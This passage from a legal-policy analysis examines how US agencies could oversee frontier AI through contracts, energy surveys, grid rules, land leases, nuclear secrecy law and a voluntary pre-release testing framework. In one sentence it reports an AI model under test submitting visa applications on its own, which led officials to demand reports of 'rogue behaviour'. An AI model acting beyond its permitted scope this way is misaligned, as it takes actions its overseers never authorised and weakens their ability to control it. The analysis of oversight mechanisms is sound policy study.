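Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A delivery clause in a government contract could make similar access enforceable for the models that agencies buy.

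### Who is covered and who can leave

In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GSA also arranged for civilian agencies to use these companies' models for a dollar or less per agency. The administration has since moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Meta let anyone download its Llama models for free, so agencies could use them without a purchase contract that could require testing or reporting.

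A new FAR clause would not automatically apply to all of these deals. OpenAI's Pentagon award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement that agencies use for research and prototypes. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* explains that such agreements are not procurement contracts and fall outside the competition statute. Pentagon officials would have to negotiate a testing term, but section 3306(a)'s limits would not apply, so they could ask for more than an ordinary contract allows.

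A company-wide clause can also leave a gap if a subsidiary signs the contract and its parent trains the models. GSA's March draft defines the contractor as the entity that contracts directly with GSA. OpenAI made its Pentagon agreement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. To reach models trained by the parent, the clause has to cover affiliates.

Resellers and cloud companies raise a similar problem. When an agency uses a developer's model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the cloud company may be the only one with a federal contract and may have no test results to hand over. The government can require the main contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts (a "flow-down"). Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a recent federal clause that combines mandatory flow-down with suspension and debarment. Carter's programme in *Kahn* reached first-tier subcontractors, but the *Su*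 majority held that Biden had exceeded his authority by including subcontractors at all.

GSA's March draft could have extended further, because it covered AI that a contractor merely used while performing a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). An engineering firm that used a chatbot to help write software for an agency might then have needed assurances from the chatbot's developer, even if that developer sold the government nothing. *Existing Authorities* goes further still, suggesting that the government bar contractors from dealing with any company that rejects the safety conditions. The institute called this "novel and aggressive" but thought it would probably hold up in court. After *Su*, that is doubtful in courts that judge such conditions by the needs of a particular purchase.

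A developer can avoid a clause by not bidding or by letting its contract expire. It could also sell agencies an older, fully tested model and leave its newest one out of the contract. During a contract, a developer generally must perform the duties it has accepted, but the government usually needs its agreement to add new ones. A developer that charges agencies a dollar loses little revenue by leaving, though it may have more trouble winning defence work later. Google and Microsoft could lose more if the clause also applies to their large federal cloud contracts.

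### Buyer or regulator

The case for broad conditions starts from *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court said the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and set its terms. The *Kahn* court relied on this when it found that Carter's limits were not mandatory, since nobody has a right to a government contract. On this view, the government needs no regulatory power over a developer to include a testing clause, because a developer that dislikes the clause can sell to someone else.

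Comparing the government to a private buyer answers a developer's complaint of coercion better than it answers the question of presidential power. Congress holds the power over federal purchasing, and the President has only what Congress delegated to him. *Justices Cement Biden's $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that lawyers for the rafting company told the Supreme Court that the Tenth Circuit had given the President a freestanding power to regulate any business the government deals with. The government's market share also makes the comparison misleading. Nebraska's attorney general said in *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Nebraska-Led Challenge* that the wage rule affected employers of one-fifth of the American workforce.

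So few companies develop frontier AI that a contract condition could cover nearly all of the industry if a handful of them agreed to it. If every leading developer accepted the company-wide clause, the government would have much of what the pending federal bills would require, without a vote in Congress. The objection that this bypasses Congress has a precedent. A 2011 draft order would have made contractors disclose political spending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose* (2012) notes that it raised questions partly because it resembled legislation that Congress had considered but not enacted.

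The Supreme Court drew a workable line between purchasing and regulation in a 1993 labour case about the Boston Harbor clean-up. A public authority could require its contractors to accept a labour agreement for that project because it was behaving as a private owner might. In an earlier case, the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of labour law, because the state was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases. By that standard, the delivery clause is ordinary purchasing, since a bank would also want to know whether a model could endanger its network. A demand for test results on every model the developer had ever trained would be harder to defend as purchasing, because few banks would ask for them. A developer could also argue that such a demand is an unconstitutional condition on doing business with the government.

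## Energy powers over data centres and nuclear information

Frontier AI developers need a great deal of electricity, and federal energy law lets the government question large energy consumers even if they sell nothing to federal agencies or foreign customers. The Energy Department also owns land that developers may want to build on, and it administers the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons information, which a capable model might help someone reconstruct.

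### Reports from large energy users

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, can demand reports from anyone whose premises are used for "major energy consumption". The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 (15 U.S.C. 772(b)) gives it this power, and the agency cites the Act in notices such as *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2023). A large data centre clearly qualifies, and refusing a mandatory survey can bring penalties of more than $10,000 a day. The information must relate to the Act's purposes, which concern energy.

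EIA has so far collected little information about data centres. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern) notes that EIA's surveys of utilities' sales tend to sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport. In March 2026, EIA began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). Each company would report on at least one site. The questions covered electricity use, cooling, on-site generation and "server metrics". EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter of 9 April that it planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

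On 27 November EIA proposed that survey as Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would run once a year from 2027 and cover every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt (MW) of computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 respondents. The notice does not list the questions or state whether answering would be mandatory. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 confidentiality law for official statistics.

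That law would make the survey much less useful for a composite scheme. It allows data collected under a statistical pledge to be used only for statistical purposes, and an official who wilfully discloses an identifiable answer can go to prison for up to five years. EIA could report how much power Tennessee's data centres use, but it could not give xAI's form to BIS to check against the company's compute reports.

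Congress has since passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its existing survey of the electricity industry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities already fill in that form, so the government could learn about a site without asking its operator.

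### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA's previous attempt to survey computing sites failed within weeks. In early 2024 it ordered 82 Bitcoin mining companies, by the count in Rowe (2024), to report their power use on Form EIA-862. Like AI developers, miners run warehouses full of specialised chips. EIA feared that a cold spell and a rising Bitcoin price would together strain the grid, so it got emergency approval from the White House budget office (OMB) and skipped the usual public comment.

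Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Waco. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) recounts their argument that miners are among the first customers to cut their demand in a cold snap. EIA offered not to enforce the survey for a month. Judge Alan Albright found the promise insufficient because it did not bind the other defendants or address the cost of answering the survey.

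The US District Court for the Western District of Texas issued a temporary restraining order on 23 February, one day after the suit began. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the court called the Energy Information Administration's (EIA) estimate of 30 minutes per survey response "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours. The court also found that EIA's facts fell "far short" of justifying emergency approval, so the decision to use the emergency process was probably arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. The order stopped EIA from collecting answers and made it lock away those it had.

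OMB withdrew its approval three days later, and the government settled on 1 March, according to Rowe (2024). EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to start again with a normal comment period.

The case settled before any final ruling. The judge objected to EIA's use of an expedited process but never questioned its power to survey miners. EIA's slow approach in 2026, with voluntary pilots before a national form, looks like a response to that defeat. Kearney, reporting for Reuters, contrasted the pilots' phased design with the miners' complaint that the earlier survey was rushed and invasive.

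### Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act

The shortcut was an exception to the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act generally requires an agency to get OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. It exempts several kinds of inquiry, including an investigation of a particular company. A subpoena to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably need no approval, but a quarterly form for the whole industry would.

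There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but OMB's regulations presume that a request addressed to all or most of an industry involves ten or more. They treat a reporting duty in a rule of general application the same way. An agency could try to rebut the presumption for a one-off study, such as one by the Federal Trade Commission, but the number of recipients is not decisive on its own.

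Ordinary approval takes several months:

1. The agency publishes its proposal and takes comments for 60 days.
2. It revises the form, sends it to OMB and publishes a second notice, which opens another 30 days of comment.
3. OMB has 60 days to decide. If it approves, it assigns a control number that lasts up to three years.

EIA's new annual survey of manufacturers gives an idea of the pace. EIA published the first notice on 9 February (EIA, 2026) and the second on 5 May (EIA, 2026), with comments due by 4 June, 115 days after the first notice. At the same pace, the second comment period for the data centre survey would end around 22 March 2027, and OMB might still need time to decide.

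Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days. The agency must show that the collection is essential to its mission and that it needs the information sooner than the normal process allows. It must also explain why it cannot follow that process, for example because public harm is likely or an unanticipated event has occurred. A new break-in by AI agents might justify emergency approval for questions about the incident, but it would not justify a permanent reporting system. A court that followed Albright would want evidence that a delay of several months would cause harm.

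Under 44 U.S.C. 3512, the government cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer a covered request that lacks a valid OMB control number, and a company can raise this defence at any stage. Most courts treat the section as a defence, not as a right to sue, which helps explain why the miners also relied on the APA. Once OMB approves the form, the defence no longer applies, whatever the questions are, so a developer that disputes their purpose has to rely on the statute that authorises the survey.

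### Federal and state power over electricity

A grid operator can delay a data centre's access to power, whereas surveys only collect information. The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides control of the grid between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales of power for resale). States regulate retail sales, local distribution and most decisions about where to build power plants. A data centre that buys its electricity from a local utility is a retail customer.

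FERC can also regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), but it cannot set retail rates. A House bill would give FERC "the sole authority" over retail rates for data centres above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

When demand jumps suddenly or electricity runs short, section 202(c) of the Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency authority to order companies to connect facilities temporarily and to generate, deliver or transmit power. Secretary Chris Wright has used it since May 2025 to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closure. During a winter storm in January 2026, he used it to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. An order that conflicts with environmental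 law expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

Section 202(c) would be a weak basis for cutting off a data centre's power to stop a training run. The section is written to get electricity to people who need it, so even in a shortage, an order to reduce a data centre's load would stretch the authority. If the grid had power to spare, the danger posed by the model being trained would not create an electricity emergency.

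### FERC's orders on large loads

In October 2025 Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting large new customers (above 20 MW) to the interstate transmission system. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Energy Secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to FERC. By April 2026 FERC was already acting region by region. Its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) recounts that it had told PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, to write clear rules for customers located beside power plants, and had approved a separate plan that another operator, SPP, proposed for large customers.

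On 18 June FERC ordered six regional operators either to defend their rules for large customers or to propose new ones. The order did less than the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (lawyers at Willkie, 2026) compared the method with earlier proceedings that had produced acceptable terms one operator at a time "while limiting litigation exposure". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did not find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

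FERC soon enforced the federal–state boundary against one of those operators, PJM. PJM had proposed a registry of large customers and a plan to cut off new ones first in a shortage if they had not arranged matching generation. In October FERC rejected the cutoff plan, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC let the registry go ahead. Utilities must now report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

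All six operators have since filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes regional rules on deposits, studies, upgrade costs and flexible service, with no national standard. It also notes that FERC left retail service and siting to the states. PJM filed on 16 November and asked for an order within 120 days. Its terms would apply to customers of 50 MW or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

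The new Act adds a national rule on who pays for the grid. FERC will set financial protections for data centres above 20 MW, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The text the Senate passed gives FERC 90 days to revise its transmission pricing policy and begin a rulemaking, and a year from its proposal to finish, according to Libnanews' *Who will pay for the electrical connection of data centres?* The 90-day deadline, counted from the signature, falls on 3 March 2027.

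### Questions about AI training

A connection agreement could in principle include a question about what the customer computes. *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976) makes it hard to overcome the objection that the answer has nothing to do with rates or reliability. In that case, civil rights groups asked FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Supreme Court refused to read the words "public interest" in the Act as a general mandate to promote the public welfare. The commission could consider discrimination only where it bore on rates, for instance by raising a utility's costs, and the same limit would apply to AI safety.

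Some questions about training are relevant to the grid. Thousands of chips in a training run compute and pause together, so a site's demand can rise or fall by many megawatts within seconds. Demand from a site that answers users' queries tends to change more smoothly. Large computing sites can also disconnect together when the voltage dips. PJM has proposed rules to keep them connected, citing an incident on 22 July 2026. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes mandatory reliability standards under FERC's supervision, has proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at high voltage, as 商傳媒 reports. Those standards can bind large users of the high-voltage system directly, even in Texas, where FERC does not control rates.

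A grid operator could therefore ask whether a site will run large training jobs, when they will start, how fast the site's power demand will change, and whether the site can pause the jobs. It could not justify asking how many operations went into training a model or how the model performed in a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, because neither answer would change how anyone runs the grid.

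Texas has asked data centre developers for more information than a federal regulator could. Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of large new data centre connections while the state's grid operator, ERCOT, surveyed more than 400 projects. TPR's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the survey form has over 250 questions, including why each project is being developed and who owns it. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, said the questions went beyond what ERCOT needs to know to decide which projects to connect.

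KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the projects had responded by 3 December, but only six had indicated that they might let ERCOT publish their individual answers. Developers waiting for a grid connection have a strong reason to answer. But FERC has only the powers in its statutes and lacks a state's general power to legislate for its residents' welfare.

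### Data centres on federal land

The government can set conditions when it leases federal land to AI developers. In Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three sites for frontier AI data centres and lease them to private companies. The companies would pay for construction, supply enough new clean power to match their demand, and meet security standards. They would also work with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, on evaluating models developed at the sites, so the power to lease land would have supported government access to models.

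President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which kept the idea of using federal land but focused on faster permits. The Energy Department then offered land at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Its solicitations have focused on private finance, power supply, site security and the developer's ability to build, and have left out Biden's general arrangement for testing the models.

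The department could restore it. One of its leasing powers, 42 U.S.C. 7256, covers property it does not currently need at sites it is closing or reconfiguring, and allows terms the Secretary considers appropriate "to promote national security or the public interest". That standard fits a testing clause much better than the Procurement Act's requirement of economy and efficiency. A lease could require the tenant to report its computing power, run specified tests, give CAISI access, and wait for clearance before releasing a model trained on the site.

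Such lease terms would be easiest to defend if they covered only work done on the leased land. A demand to test models that the tenant trains elsewhere would raise the same objections as a company-wide contract clause. The larger weakness is that a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land nearby, so the government can ask only for what developers would accept in exchange for a quicker permit and a ready power connection.

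### Restricted Data and nuclear testing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 controls Restricted Data, which it defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition has no exception for private work, so a physicist who independently worked out a secret weapon design could be holding Restricted Data without having seen a government document. This is why people call such information "born secret".

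A language model could combine public papers into a design that the government still treats as secret. Passing Restricted Data to someone is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe it will have that effect. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had used only public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

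These provisions give a developer a strong reason to find out what its model knows about weapons design, but they do not require it to run a test. The developer's staff may also be unable to judge the results. An engineer without a security clearance cannot tell whether the model's answer about an implosion device is classified information or an error, and an official who confirmed it might disclose Restricted Data. Reliable tests therefore have to take place in classified facilities with staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads. Anthropic has submitted models to such testing by agreement since 2024.

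Without an agreement, the government could use section 161(c) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows investigations and subpoenas to help administer or enforce the Act. The Energy Department could probably require a developer to produce records of nuclear questions and answers, including existing test results. Like section 705 of the Defense Production Act, section 161(c) does not clearly let officials order new tests.

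If testers found that a model readily gave out Restricted Data, the government would have a serious case for an injunction against offering it in that form. This is the closest energy law comes to a release hold, but a court would need evidence about the particular model before acting. It also covers only nuclear information, so it may not reach a model that can attack a bank's network or help someone grow a pathogen.

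### From megawatts to models

Power use can reveal which sites are big enough to train a frontier model. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The main size thresholds then correspond to very different training capacities:

| Threshold | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW (proposed EIA survey) | about 700 | about 11 years |
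| 20 MW (new Act) | about 14,000 | about 200 days |
| 50 MW (PJM's proposed terms) | about 36,000 | about 81 days |

The EIA survey would therefore include many sites that could not realistically train a frontier model, while a 50 MW register would include most single sites that could train one within a few months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so any fixed threshold in megawatts will miss more of them over time. A developer can also split a training run between several smaller sites.

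Regulators hardly need legal powers to locate large data centres. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes a Harvard-led study that confirmed 403 large sites from satellite images and building outlines. The researchers estimated electricity use from each site's maximum capacity, and energy reports could replace those estimates with measurements. Grid data may omit electricity generated on site, such as by gas plants that developers build themselves.

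Even exact electricity bills omit most of what an overseer wants to know. A cluster training a new model for three months may use about as much power as one running an old model for customers over the same period. A landlord's bill may combine several tenants' use. Later fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little power. A pending House bill on AI data centres above 50 MW would not fill these gaps, because operators would report on environmental effects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). BIS could use a list of large sites to decide whom to question under section 705, but it would have to get the facts about the models from the developers.

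## Voluntary testing backed by the threat of other powers

In 2026 the government obtained early access to frontier models, and in one case a slower release, mostly by asking. No statute required the companies to agree. But in June the same administration had used export law to take Anthropic's two most capable models off the market, and every other developer knew this. The arrangement therefore combines an executive order and a set of agreements, which state what the government wants, with powers that Congress granted for other purposes, which give companies a reason to go along.

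### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days with each new model, but the White House cancelled a signing planned for May amid worries about slowing American companies.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It does so with a classified benchmark of their ability to attack computer systems. The order also told officials to design a framework within 60 days under which a developer can:

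- ask whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no period between those two releases and includes no request to delay a public launch. Its benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a pathogen would not qualify.

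Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out compulsion under other laws, because section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already hold. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer. Commerce could write to Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order, although the Brennan Center pointed out that the order had given the department only a consultative role in developing the tests.

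### Testing agreements and the GPT-5.6 launch

Some of the testing agreements predate the order. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models to CAISI before the order appeared, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Semafor reported that officials then told CAISI to stop this work while they carried out the order. CAISI's director and the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls both attended a meeting with Anthropic about the June restrictions. Because the same officials were handling both voluntary testing and export enforcement, a developer could hardly regard them as separate matters.

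OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 that month. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The order does not mention a release hold, but for those 12 days OpenAI observed something close to one under a framework that officials were still writing.

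### The August framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote about it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings. Those people are relying largely on memory, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document.

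According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. In Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source says the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

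Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing this late makes the results more accurate, since later training can change what a model does, but it misses accidents during development, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Excluding open-weight models is harder to justify. A company can withdraw a closed model if a flaw appears after launch, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open models.

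Neither the order nor the reported framework includes compute reporting, the duty best supported by existing statutes. The government has therefore been negotiating for more intrusive duties without pursuing the one it could most easily impose.

### The accord and the task force

Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The audit reports go to the board committee, not the government, and the committee enforces any repairs.

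CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and accepted dates for some of this. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

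Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It began by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this instruction to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

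The task force could issue that warning without a statute, but it would need one to punish a company for ignoring it. Clayton told CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads the task force's law enforcement committee, and his agency is investigating several of the same companies.

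According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes studying whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of breaches and jailbreaks. Officials would have little reason to study this if they thought the October instruction was already binding. The task force's 120 days, counted from its first meeting on 15 October, end on 12 February 2027.

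### The claim of de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," he writes. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. He treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model, and the GPT-5.6 launch as evidence that the threat worked.

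Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. He objects that officials can use the present system to favour friends without anyone finding out. For instance, they could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, also told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

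The first evidence for the contrary reading is the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing two years before Commerce restricted anyone's model. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April, before the order. On the day Trump signed the order, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had commercial reasons as well as safety concerns, since compulsory reviews favour large companies that can afford them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Hoefer describing the framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Another source said that companies wanted to be in the government's "good graces".

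Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the laboratories saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". So they were already worried about compulsion before the June letter, although nobody had compelled them.

The contrary reading explains government access well, because developers had offered it and one had asked Congress to require it, but it doesn't account well for the GPT-5.6 launch. Altman's statement shows that OpenAI wanted to release the model and held back when officials asked. "Licensing" is still too strong a word legally, since OpenAI would have committed no offence by launching openly on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a rival's models, and a company planning a launch has to allow for that risk whether or not the letter was lawful.

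### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may ask, argue and criticise, but they may not coerce. The Supreme Court has drawn this line mainly in free speech cases, beginning with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor, listing titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer also called to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Court held that this compliance was not voluntary and that the state was running a system of informal censorship.

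*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more direct power. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's head of financial regulation, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated insurance violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, her authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Vullo could still pursue real violations of insurance law, but she could not offer leniency in exchange for suppressing someone else's advocacy.

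*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, shows how hard it can be to prove that government pressure caused harm. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the personal stake required to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. A plaintiff had to link a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the removal of the plaintiff's own posts, and show that this was likely to happen again.

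### A developer that agrees after a rival's restriction

Suppose a developer lets the NSA test its next model two weeks after Commerce restricts a competitor's exports. The timing suggests that the developer agreed out of fear, but to win in court it must show that officials conveyed a threat, and an export order against one company does not necessarily threaten others. *Bantam Books* helps the developer because it allows the threat to be implied and does not require the official who makes it to have the power to carry it out.

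The most useful evidence would be:

- The wording of the request. A message that asks for a staged launch and stops there is persuasion. If the official adds that Commerce can send a letter the same afternoon, it is probably a threat.
- The developer's plans before the restriction. Board minutes or a launch schedule could show that it would otherwise have refused testing or released the model sooner.
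- The treatment of companies that refused. By David Sacks's account, the June letter followed a refusal by Anthropic, and another developer could cite that to show that refusing had a price.
- The connection between the demand and the power behind it. An export official who asks for test results while considering an export licence is doing ordinary work. An FTC official who offered to drop a consumer protection case in return for a delayed launch would look much more like Vullo.

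OpenAI would have a weak claim over testing, because it had agreed to testing since 2024 and publicly asked for more. Its claim over the launch would be stronger on causation, because the company and Altman both said publicly that the request changed the plan. But neither mentioned a threat, and the claim would fail without one.

A start-up that wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June would have the same good evidence of causation, which is better than what the *Murthy* plaintiffs had. But its lack of access ended within two weeks. To get an injunction, it would have to show that officials were likely to ask for another delay, that OpenAI would probably agree because of pressure, and that the start-up would again be left out.

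All three precedents protect speech, and a test of whether a model can break into a network is not obviously aimed at speech. A secret demand to change a model's political answers before release would be aimed at speech, and this is what Conner fears. A developer challenging an ordinary security test would probably have to argue instead that officials had threatened to use a power they did not have. A court might then find no final agency action to review, because a request that a company may decline usually has no legal effect.

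### What a voluntary scheme gains and loses

Voluntary testing saved the government a great deal of time. Officials produced the framework in 60 days, whereas BIS never finished the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. Consent also avoids most of the statutory limits, since a company can agree to run new tests or delay a domestic release even where no statute lets officials require it. Officials can change the tests whenever models improve, without publishing a proposal or answering comments.

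They gained this speed by forgoing published criteria. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public benchmark for hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train models to score just below the threshold, but this does not explain the missing rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would keep the sensitive test questions secret.

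Companies have not been treated equally either. Three of the largest commented on the draft, while companies that the White House did not invite to the August briefing had to guess what it contained. Any developer may ask whether its model is covered, but a small one has to approach an intelligence agency without knowing what it would be agreeing to. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

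Enforcement is the hardest problem, because the order gives officials no penalty to impose if a developer refuses access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that keeping the framework private was "baffling" and objected to relying on "secret, voluntary rules". If a developer refused, officials could accept the refusal, which would show every other company that it could refuse too, or they could respond through export controls, contracts or an investigation. But punishing a refusal that way would give the next company that agreed much stronger evidence that its consent was not voluntary.

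## Whether several partial powers add up to a larger one

No statute examined so far lets an official hold back a model's release to private customers in the United States, unless the model gives out nuclear secrets. To defend such a hold anyway, government lawyers would have to argue that the existing powers together allow more than any one does alone.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

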